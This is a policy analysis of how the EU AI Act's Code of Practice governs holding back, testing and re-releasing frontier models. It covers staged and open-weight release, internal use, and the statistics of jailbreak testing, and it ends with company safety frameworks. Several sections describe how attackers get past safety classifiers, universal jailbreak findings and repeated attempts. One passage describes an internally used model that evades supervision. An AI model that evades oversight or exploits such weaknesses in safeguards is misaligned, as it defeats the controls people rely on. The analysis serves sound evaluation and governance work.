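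Limiting access reduces some risks more than others. It should greatly reduce the risk of mass manipulation, which depends on reaching many people. It reduces the risk of loss of control less, because a single customer who gives the model wide permissions and little supervision might be enough to cause it. Limiting access can increase a risk if the vetted users receive a version with fewer refusals, as security researchers often need. A signatory has to describe each version in its Model Report, including how the safeguards and risks differ, so it can't assess only the version that refuses more.

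### Whether a small launch postpones the assessment

The Code requires a provider to finish the full assessment before giving its first EU customer access, even if only a few customers get the model before a wider launch. This is because, on the Commission's reading, supplying the first EU customer already places the model on the market. In the example above, the assessment is due before the first of the fifty specialists logs in, if that specialist works for a customer in the EU.

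Calling a launch a test probably does not keep it from counting as placing the model on the market. The EU AI Act makes an exception for testing AI systems in real-world conditions, if the test meets certain requirements, but its definition of such testing does not mention general-purpose models. Giving outside evaluators access is presumably different, because the Code normally requires independent evaluations as part of the assessment, and it would be circular if arranging one counted as a release.

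A signatory to the Code may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, including its justification for considering the risks acceptable.

The rules are weaker when the provider later expands access. Only the first supply counts as placing a model on the market, so going from fifty users to 10 million does not, although that step may raise the risk far more than the first one. The Code requires an updated report and a new full assessment when the model's use changes materially. But it explicitly requires the update before the change reaches the market only for deliberate changes to the model itself. For other changes, the signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of them.

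A signatory still may not expand access if it can foresee that the risks will become unacceptable, so the gap concerns evidence and timing more than permission. The provider can close it by stating in the first Model Report that its justification holds only for up to fifty vetted users, so that any planned expansion clearly calls for a new assessment. The Code also lists user access as a possible trigger for the lighter tests, so a provider could schedule one round at 100 users and another at 500. If the report for a staged release contains no such limit on users, an AI Office reviewer should ask why.

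Starting outside the EU postpones the duty. But if an American customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market. The original developer is then responsible as its provider, unless it has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the customer becomes responsible. A provider that wants to run a trial only in the United States should therefore put the exclusion in its contracts from the start.

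### Open-weight models

Withdrawal and recall are much less effective for an open-weight model. The provider can withdraw the model by deleting it from its download page, but people who already have a copy can keep it and pass it on. The provider cannot recall the model because it cannot disable those copies. A free and open-source licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act, so the provider must meet the same safety standard with fewer ways to correct a mistake.

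A mistake also exposes the public for longer when the model's parameters have been published. If a provider wrongly judges a hosted model acceptable and discovers the error after a month, it can shut off access, and the public has been exposed for one month. If it has published the parameters and the model stays useful to attackers for three years, the exposure lasts 36 months. For the expected exposure to be the same, all else being equal, the provider would have to be 36 times less likely to make the error with the published model. If the chance of error is 5% for the hosted model, it would have to be about 0.14% for the published one, and no current evaluation of a frontier model is likely to justify that much confidence.

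*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance for this decision. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. They argue that a provider should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight release than for a hosted service, and should judge the model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get it to do.

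Their main reason is that few safeguards survive release. Attackers can run the model without its classifier and undo its safety training with a small number of harmful examples. A few steps of further training can often restore dangerous knowledge that the model was made to forget. Most users lack the skill to do this, but one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, but a user can still give the model the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

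One approach sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and ready for full release, only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and maliciously modified versions of it. In the yellow zone, the provider should restrict or stage the release, for example by hosting the model while studying whether to publish the parameters. In the red zone, the provider should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the provider can only work with others, such as the platforms that distribute copies.

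Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the parameters after finishing its safety evaluations. This order seems right, but the hosted stages show how people misuse a model with its safeguards intact and provide little evidence of what people could do after removing them. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the form of release changes. When moving from an API to a download, the provider should fine-tune the model for harmful purposes itself and measure the result.

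Supporters of open release answer that a model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available, and that defenders benefit from running and adapting it on their own machines. Tse and colleagues accept both points and recommend only light measures for models well behind the frontier. They also share the "boiling frog" worry that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. The argument for open release is weakest for a model at or above the frontier, because attackers have no comparable model available and nobody has yet seen how the capability will be used.

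Their framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But every signatory to the Code must assess this risk, which the Code defines partly as humans losing the ability to reliably shut a model down. A provider cannot shut down copies it does not host, so it would need to explain why this does not matter for its model. The explanation may be easy for a model with weak autonomous abilities.

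### Internal use

A provider that withholds a model from the market can still use it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used several of their 2026 models in-house before release. The paper cites a May 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

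Internal use avoids the risk of misuse by outsiders, but other risks remain. Companies use their best models to write code and help develop the next generation of models. A model that tends to evade supervision could do more damage inside the company than in a customer's chat window, because it may have access to the company's training code and safety systems. The Code defines insider threats to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

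It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers internal use, and Pistillo sets out the arguments on each side. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, and under one of its recitals, providers' obligations apply once a model is placed on the market. A separate exclusion covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that uses an unreleased model only for AI research could rely on all three provisions to argue that the Act does not cover that use.

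Pistillo finds the opposite case more persuasive for most internal use. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface to be useful to staff, and adding these makes it part of an AI system. Under the same recital, putting that system into service places the model on the market. The Act defines putting into service to include supply "for own use in the Union", so on this argument a provider can place a model on the market without selling it.

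The argument is plausible, but a recital helps to interpret a law and does not create duties by itself. The words "in the Union" also limit the argument, because the largest developers are American. A company that gives a coding agent to engineers in its Paris office is much more clearly covered than one that keeps it in San Francisco. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in the EU use the system's output, but this reading moves further from the ordinary meaning of a market. California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

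The Code's glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", and Measure 4.2 allows use only if the risks are acceptable. So a signatory that finds a covered model too dangerous to sell must also assess whether internal use is acceptable before continuing it. Internal use may well be acceptable if, for example, a few researchers use the model in an isolated environment with full logging. It is less likely to be acceptable if the model can change the company's code without review.

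It is still unclear which models are covered. If a model later goes on the market, the duties cover its whole lifecycle, including the months of internal use. But a provider that never intends to release a model could argue that it is only a research model, which falls outside the Act's definition and therefore outside the Code, which adopts the Act's definitions. Models kept in-house because they are too dangerous to sell would then receive the least oversight.

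Timing is a problem even for models that are clearly covered. The AI Office learns of such a model early, through the provider's notification and the provider's general framework. But the Code does not automatically require a full assessment until just before market release, and the Model Report is due only when the model is released. A signatory could use a model internally for six months after only the lighter tests, without having to show the AI Office why it considered that use acceptable. It would be safer to complete the full assessment before anyone outside the testing team uses the model, and to repeat the relevant parts before each large increase in the model's permissions.

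## Repeating the risk assessment after safeguards are added

A provider that has held a model back and added a safeguard must complete the second round of assessment required by Measure 4.2 of the Code before releasing the model. Measure 1.2, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, makes this round part of the full assessment due before launch, but lets signatories reuse earlier results that are still appropriate.

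Suppose a provider puts a classifier in front of a model that is good at finding software flaws. The provider first checks whether the classifier creates new risks, such as an employee switching it off for a friend. It then measures how often people get past the classifier and revises its estimate of the risk. Finally, it compares the new estimate with the same acceptance criteria as before, including a safety margin in case the classifier fails. If the model still doesn't meet the criteria, the provider repeats the process, and the Code doesn't limit how many times it can do so.

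The more the decision relies on a safeguard, the more testing that safeguard needs. A classifier that is the only barrier between the public and a dangerous capability therefore needs far more testing than one of several safeguards on a model slightly above a limit. An appendix to the Code requires signatories to test safeguards under attack and to consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

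### What carries over from the first assessment

The provider can usually reuse the results of tests of what the model can do without safeguards, because adding a classifier doesn't change the model's own abilities. In the earlier example, where the tier began at 50%, the model's adjusted score is still 52% after the provider adds a classifier. The results remain usable as long as the tools available to the model and the best elicitation methods have not changed much since the test.

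Retraining is harder to judge because it changes the model itself. A model trained to refuse may fail a capability test by declining to answer, which can look like inability. The Code therefore requires signatories to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to detect refusals that artificially lower the score. If the provider claims only that the model now refuses, it can keep using the old capability score as an upper limit, provided the retraining added no new abilities. A provider that claims the dangerous knowledge is gone needs new tests, including attempts to restore that knowledge.

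OpenAI has repeated capability tests even for close variants of a model it had already assessed. Before launch, it tested GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses security researchers less often. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), the company placed it in the same cyber risk category as the original GPT-5.6 Sol, which is High, one that falls below Critical. For a later update, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company checked the models against its thresholds again and kept its existing safeguards. It measured capability at the models' maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and safety at the lowest effort, because most people use the models that way.

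Earlier results about the safeguards mostly do not carry over to the new assessment, because nobody has attacked the new safeguard yet and older ones may behave differently alongside it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round the model's safeguards) can vary with its operating state, so a single test in the default state can miss weaknesses. The study covered only a limited range of states, but it is a good reason not to assume that a safeguard tested in a chatbot will hold in a coding agent.

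The provider also needs to include in its risk assessment how often the safeguards block harmless work, because these errors also affect defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can also get in the way of harmless users, and it lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cyber tasks, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. It still reduced mistaken blocks compared with Fable 5 at launch.

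A provider can estimate side effects before launch by replaying old traffic. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model regenerate the final reply, and uses automatic labels to count the replies that break its rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted about as many violations overall as for GPT-5.5, though it predicted a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. A provider could run a new classifier over the same kind of sample and count the harmless requests it would block.

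A provider should run its last tests on the exact configuration that customers will use, because some failures appear only in that version. In tests of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

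### The comparison in the Model Report

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to compare the systemic risks of the fully elicited model with those of the model once its safeguards are in place. The difference is how much risk the safeguards have to remove.

In the earlier invented example, a public release without safeguards led to 2 successful attacks a year, and the limit was 0.01. The safeguards therefore have to cut the risk by a factor of 200 by stopping 99.5% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and more once the provider adds a safety margin. If the unprotected model led to only 0.02 successful attacks a year, stopping half of them would be enough. A classifier that reliably stops 90% of attacks would easily meet the limit in this second case, but would fall far short of it in the first.

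Anthropic published a comparison of this kind for Claude Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards, and Claude Fable 5, the version with them. Mythos 5 was the most capable model the company had evaluated on cyber tasks. Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect cyber work and hand it to that model. Fable 5 could still be less safe than Opus 4.8, because anyone who got past the classifiers would have the abilities of Mythos 5. An ordinary benchmark does not try to get past them, so it only measures performance when the safeguard works. The provider needs attack tests to find out how often it fails.

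Comparisons between two different models are less informative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the improvement. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but Astra is also more capable, so each request that gets through may do more harm.

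The Model Report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. On a natural reading, these include results from rounds in which an earlier version of a safeguard failed. The report must explain how testers scored the results and provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory also describes each safeguard's limitations. The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make such behaviour harder to spot later.

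Measure 7.2 covers the signatory's reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These conditions are most useful when they are specific enough to check. "The safeguards become less effective" is too vague, whereas the company and the AI Office would both know when to reopen the decision if the condition were "outside testers take less than 20 hours to find a jailbreak that works on most requests."

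### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers attack the new safeguard 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a true success rate of 1%, this is:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

If 300 attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without a success, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*.

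A rate of 1% may sound low, but attackers can try again. The chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

A provider can thus truthfully report that nobody broke its safeguard in 300 attempts, even though a persistent attacker would probably break it within 200. This is one reason to combine a classifier with account monitoring. If the provider closes an account after ten suspicious attempts and the attacker cannot open another, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%.

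Retries also increase how much testing a provider needs. In the example above, the safeguards had to stop 99.5% of attacks. If every attacker tries only once, about 600 attempts without a success would support that claim. If every attacker tries 200 times, the success rate per attempt can be at most about 0.0025%, and the provider would need roughly 120,000 attempts without a success. Few providers could run that many by hand, so most would have to automate much of the testing or use other safeguards that limit retries.

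All of these figures depend on assumptions that real tests often break, such as the independence of attempts. If the 300 attempts are small variations on ten ideas, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the provider has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. An attacker's attempts may not be independent either. Two hundred near-identical attempts are less likely to produce at least one success than 200 different ones, so 87% would be too high. But once someone publishes a method that works, almost every later attempt with it succeeds, and the old rate is no longer a good estimate.

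The calculation also assumes that testers are as skilled as the attackers and that the scoring catches every success. Most large tests use an AI model to score the answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains that these scorers use different definitions of success, so one may count a response as a jailbreak when another does not. If a provider changes its scorer between the first and second assessments, the safeguard may appear to improve when it hasn't.

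### Two recent safeguard evaluations

The most detailed published example of retesting a safeguard after each redesign is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four classifier systems against people who competed for rewards. The participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A flaw counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's. This is the same comparison specified in Measure 7.3.

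| System | High-risk flaws found | Test queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate checks on questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages: a cheap check, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
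| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The flaw rate fell at each step, but the figures for any single system are uncertain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the production version's result alone does not firmly establish that it is better than the first. The three later systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate, which is better evidence of progress. The comparison is still imperfect because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards along the way, and the classifiers protected different models.

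The results for the third system show that the outcome of an assessment can depend on who does the testing. None of the competitors found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions, despite making 569,000 queries. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find such strategies, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A provider that had relied on the competition alone would have concluded that nobody could find one.

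Attackers found one high-risk flaw in the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Ten people working full time for three months would put in about 4,800 hours and, at the same rate, find almost three. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the provider notices and closes each flaw, and on how much harm the model's answers could do in the meantime.

Getting past a safeguard can make a model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. It seems unwise for a provider to subtract this loss from the residual risk without fresh measurements, since the loss differed so much between the two attacks, and newer research suggests that it disappears as models become more capable.

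The second evaluation cites that research. In it, an outside organisation, FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of several companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining publicly known techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. To save money, they tried every attack on eight requests per area, retested the promising ones on 24 new requests, and used all 72 requests only for attacks that passed both rounds. The new requests matter because, among 1,500 attacks, some will do well on the first eight by luck.

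They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5, they found 63 among the random attacks and 385 among the expert ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 and 231. Experts succeeded with 77% of their attacks on Grok 4.5, while about 6% of random combinations worked. A test that uses only random attacks can greatly understate what a skilled person would achieve.

Timm and colleagues also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In each of the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. A provider that retested only biology would have recorded a complete success. This is a good argument for the Code's rule of starting again from risk identification.

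The two strongest models had a result of zero, but some attacks could still work on them. An attack that worked on 40% of requests would have failed the first stage and counted as zero, though it could be very useful to a criminal. The test found no successes among 1,000 random combinations, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The full set contains more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of them could work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be especially effective against strong safeguards. Timm and colleagues present their standard as a minimum and say that meeting it does not guarantee a secure model.

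They handled the scoring unusually well by checking their automatic scorers against 600 responses that people had labelled. The scorers counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If a provider's scorer misses the same share, 300 attempts with no recorded success are consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.3%, and the provider needs about 390 such attempts to support an upper bound of 1%. The miss rate was measured mostly on models that testers broke often, so it may differ for a model with strong safeguards.

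FAR.AI also expresses the result as a cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models below an estimated $14,000, while Timm and colleagues put the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving a dollar amount is a more honest way to report that no jailbreak was found, because it shows where the search stopped. The estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attack would cost.

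### Testing until the safeguard passes

Because the Code allows any number of rounds, a provider can keep changing its safeguard and testing again until it gets the result it needs. Suppose a test wrongly passes a weak safeguard 10% of the time. If the safeguard stays weak and the provider repeats the test up to five times, the chance that it passes at least once is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

This assumes that the rounds are independent and that the changes between them don't help. In practice, the chance of a false pass may be higher. A provider that learns which attacks succeeded will usually block only those attacks. If it then runs the same test again, the safeguard will almost certainly pass, whether or not it can stop anything else. The old attacks can confirm that the repair works, but the provider needs new ones to find out whether the safeguard has improved in general.

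Suppose instead that some repairs do help. The provider thinks each repair has a 20% chance of making the safeguard strong enough, and its test passes 90% of strong safeguards and 10% of weak ones. Out of 100 repairs, 18 would produce strong safeguards that pass, and 8 would leave weak safeguards that pass. So a safeguard that passes still has a 31% chance of being weak. The provider should be more cautious about a pass if earlier repairs have repeatedly failed.

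One remedy is to decide in advance how many rounds to allow and what counts as a pass. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 10% over five rounds, each round may wrongly pass a weak safeguard only about 2% of the time. If a weak safeguard is one that an attacker defeats on 1% of attempts, each round then needs about 385 attempts without a successful attack, instead of the 230 needed for a single round. The provider should also decide in advance what happens after a fifth failure, such as redesigning the safeguard or releasing the model only to vetted customers, because pressure to launch will otherwise tend to lead to a sixth round.

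Redesigning a safeguard can be better than patching it again. CyberScoop reported that government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. A redesign makes the next assessment larger, because fewer of the old results about the safeguards still apply. The extra work is probably worthwhile when a flaw comes from how the safeguard works, since similar attacks would still succeed after a patch.

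Outside evaluators help because they have less reason to want the model to pass and bring attacks that the provider has not prepared for. The Code normally requires them, and it bars signatories from storing or analysing the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, so a provider can't secretly train its safeguard on the test. But the provider needs the details of an attack to defend against it. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, says that they share what they find with companies, who "try to fix it, report something back to us". Once the institute has shared an attack, it is of little use for the next test, so evaluators could disclose some of their successful attacks and keep others for the retest.

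GPT-5.6 shows most clearly how much the choice of evaluator matters. According to OpenAI's system card, as reported by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after launch and found no universal cyber jailbreaks. The repairs may explain part of the difference, but the evaluators also tested differently. AISI's attackers could spend hours adapting their methods to one model, while FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks. A provider that quoted only FAR.AI's result would give a misleading picture of its safeguards.

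Repeated testing can show whether safeguards are getting harder to break. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although testers could still get past the safeguards of every system. If every safeguard eventually fails, a provider can reasonably promise that breaking its safeguards takes a known amount of skilled work and that it will respond within a stated time, but not that nobody will break them. OpenAI takes roughly this approach for GPT-5.6. It spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, continues the search after launch, and commits to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" those that people report. OpenAI says AISI's work on the company's biological safeguards is also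 continuous rather than tied to a single launch.

### Changes after release and urgent repairs

After launch, Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include the monitoring warnings described earlier, one of the conditions in the signatory's own report coming true, and a material change in the model through further training or more computing power per request.

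Whether a new jailbreak reopens the risk assessment depends partly on what the provider claimed in its justification. If the provider claimed that nobody could get past the classifier, the first successful jailbreak undermines that claim. If it assumed that attackers would succeed every few months and that it would fix each jailbreak within a day, a single jailbreak is consistent with that assumption. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after its suspension, it published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A provider could use such a scale to decide in advance which jailbreaks reopen the assessment.

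The signatory must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. For the most capable models on the market, it must also provide an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the full assessment and the new report before making the change.

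This rule clearly covers a provider that loosens a classifier to reduce complaints or replaces it with a cheaper one. In the Anthropic study, the two-stage system cost less than a fifth as much to run as the previous system and had almost the same rate of flaws. Nobody could have known that without testing, so a provider should finish the assessment before making such a change.

An urgent repair is harder to classify. Suppose somebody publishes a way past a provider's classifier, and a day later the provider has a stricter version that stops it. A full round of evaluations might take 20 business days. If the provider had to complete it before deploying the new version, the old classifier would stay in use for about a month after the way past it became public.

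The better reading is that a purely protective repair can be deployed immediately. The published attack undermined the justification, so the repair did not trigger the update. The update is still due within a reasonable time, but it can follow the repair. The Code's aim of reducing systemic risk supports this reading, because delaying the repair by a month would increase the risk.

The stricter reading has reasonable support. Measure 7.6 has no explicit exception for emergencies, and a model with different safeguards counts as a different version of the model under the Code's glossary. A provider may also be wrong that a repair only reduces risk. Retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the original problem, and a new classifier may miss attacks that the old one caught.

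How much assessment a repair needs before it goes live should depend on the kind of repair. Closing accounts or switching off a feature needs none. A new classifier can go live immediately if the old one keeps running beside it and either can block a request, because together they stop everything the old one stopped. The provider still has to check afterwards how many harmless requests the new one blocks. A retrained model should go through at least a short set of tests first, and the provider can restrict access while it runs them. The provider should complete the full assessment before it restores full access or switches off the old classifier, because either step deliberately loosens the safeguards.

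Even after an immediate repair, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary if the provider cannot yet say that the repaired version's risks are acceptable.

### The shortcut for similar models

The Code requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The signatory compares the two models for each systemic risk. The new model qualifies if the signatory foresees no materially different route to harm, the model scores no higher on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The signatory may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, but must leave a wide enough safety margin for errors in the comparison.

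If a model qualifies, the signatory does not need outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to give independent researchers free access to the model after launch. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates. The signatory still has to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

The shortcut will rarely help a provider that has just held a model back. The provider cannot use the failed version as the reference model, because a reference model must have acceptable risks. It could compare the new model with an older one already on the market, but a model strong enough to cause concern will probably score higher on the benchmarks than the older one. The shortcut suits small updates to a model that has already passed, or a smaller and cheaper version of that model.

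A provider should not qualify solely on benchmark results obtained with its classifier switched on. Fable 5, for example, scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks only because its classifiers passed those tasks to Opus 4.8. Outside evaluators are most needed when a provider relies this heavily on a safeguard.

If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because of a serious incident, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. But if the incident gives the signatory reason to think the newer model's risks are also unacceptable, it must act under Measure 4.2 without waiting for the six months to pass.

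## What AI companies' own policies say about holding back a model

A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and when the developer will hold a model back. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks.

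The Code of Practice covers only models supplied in the EU, so elsewhere a company's own policy is often the most specific written rule on release. These policies are voluntary, but they can have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

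### What a threshold does

Suppose that in March a model crosses a company's threshold for help with biological weapons, and the classifier that would block such help won't be ready until June. If the policy forbids releasing any model above the threshold, the company must still hold the model back in June, because a classifier doesn't change what the model can do. If the policy makes release conditional on safeguards, the company waits until June and launches if the classifier works. If the policy only lists safeguards the company plans to have, the company can launch in March and publish a report on which ones are missing.

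An absolute ban is the easiest rule to check, but it gives up the benefits of a model that good safeguards could have made safe. It also gives the company a strong reason to conclude that the model is just below the threshold. A conditional rule weakens that incentive, but if the policy doesn't specify how well the safeguards have to work, the company can meet the condition with a weak classifier.

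Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to make deployment conditional. The version that applied in 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and confirmed through a follow-up assessment that the model didn't need stronger ones. This process is close to the Code's loop. The policy allowed some flexibility if Anthropic couldn't implement the safeguards immediately, in which case it promised to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level until they were ready.

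### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment in a complete rewrite of the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

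For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic's recommendation to all developers is much stricter than its own plan. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen parameters. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. It could carry out this plan in full and still release a model that a determined state programme could jailbreak.

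Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite:

- Capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
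- Governments acted slowly, and policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- Some of the safeguards for higher capability levels may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges this situation has not yet arisen.

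There are good objections to each reason. Ambiguity is a weak reason for Anthropic to relax its own rule, though it does make it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. When the company was unsure in the past, it took the cautious view and added the safeguards. Slow government action makes a company's own commitment more important, since there is less to replace it. And a company that can't build a safeguard can still pause, which was the purpose of the original commitment. A pause would be hard on the company, but a promise to pause makes little difference if the company drops it before it becomes hard to keep.

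The collective-action argument is stronger, but every leading developer can make it by pointing to the others, which recreates the "boiling frog" problem. The argument also depends on the untested assumption that a pause would not lead competitors or governments to follow.

In Anthropic's defence, it considered keeping the old wording and defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly making it meaningless. Anthropic also kept its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse among the measures it will take regardless of what competitors do. The policy change therefore matters most for future models whose dangers call for safeguards that don't exist yet.

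### When Anthropic still has to delay

An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

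Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which seems the most likely case and may be the most dangerous. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it is free to do so. Because this describes only what the company may do, nobody could hold it to a pause.

Both commitments also apply only to highly capable models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that is dangerous only because of the information it can provide about biology triggers neither commitment.

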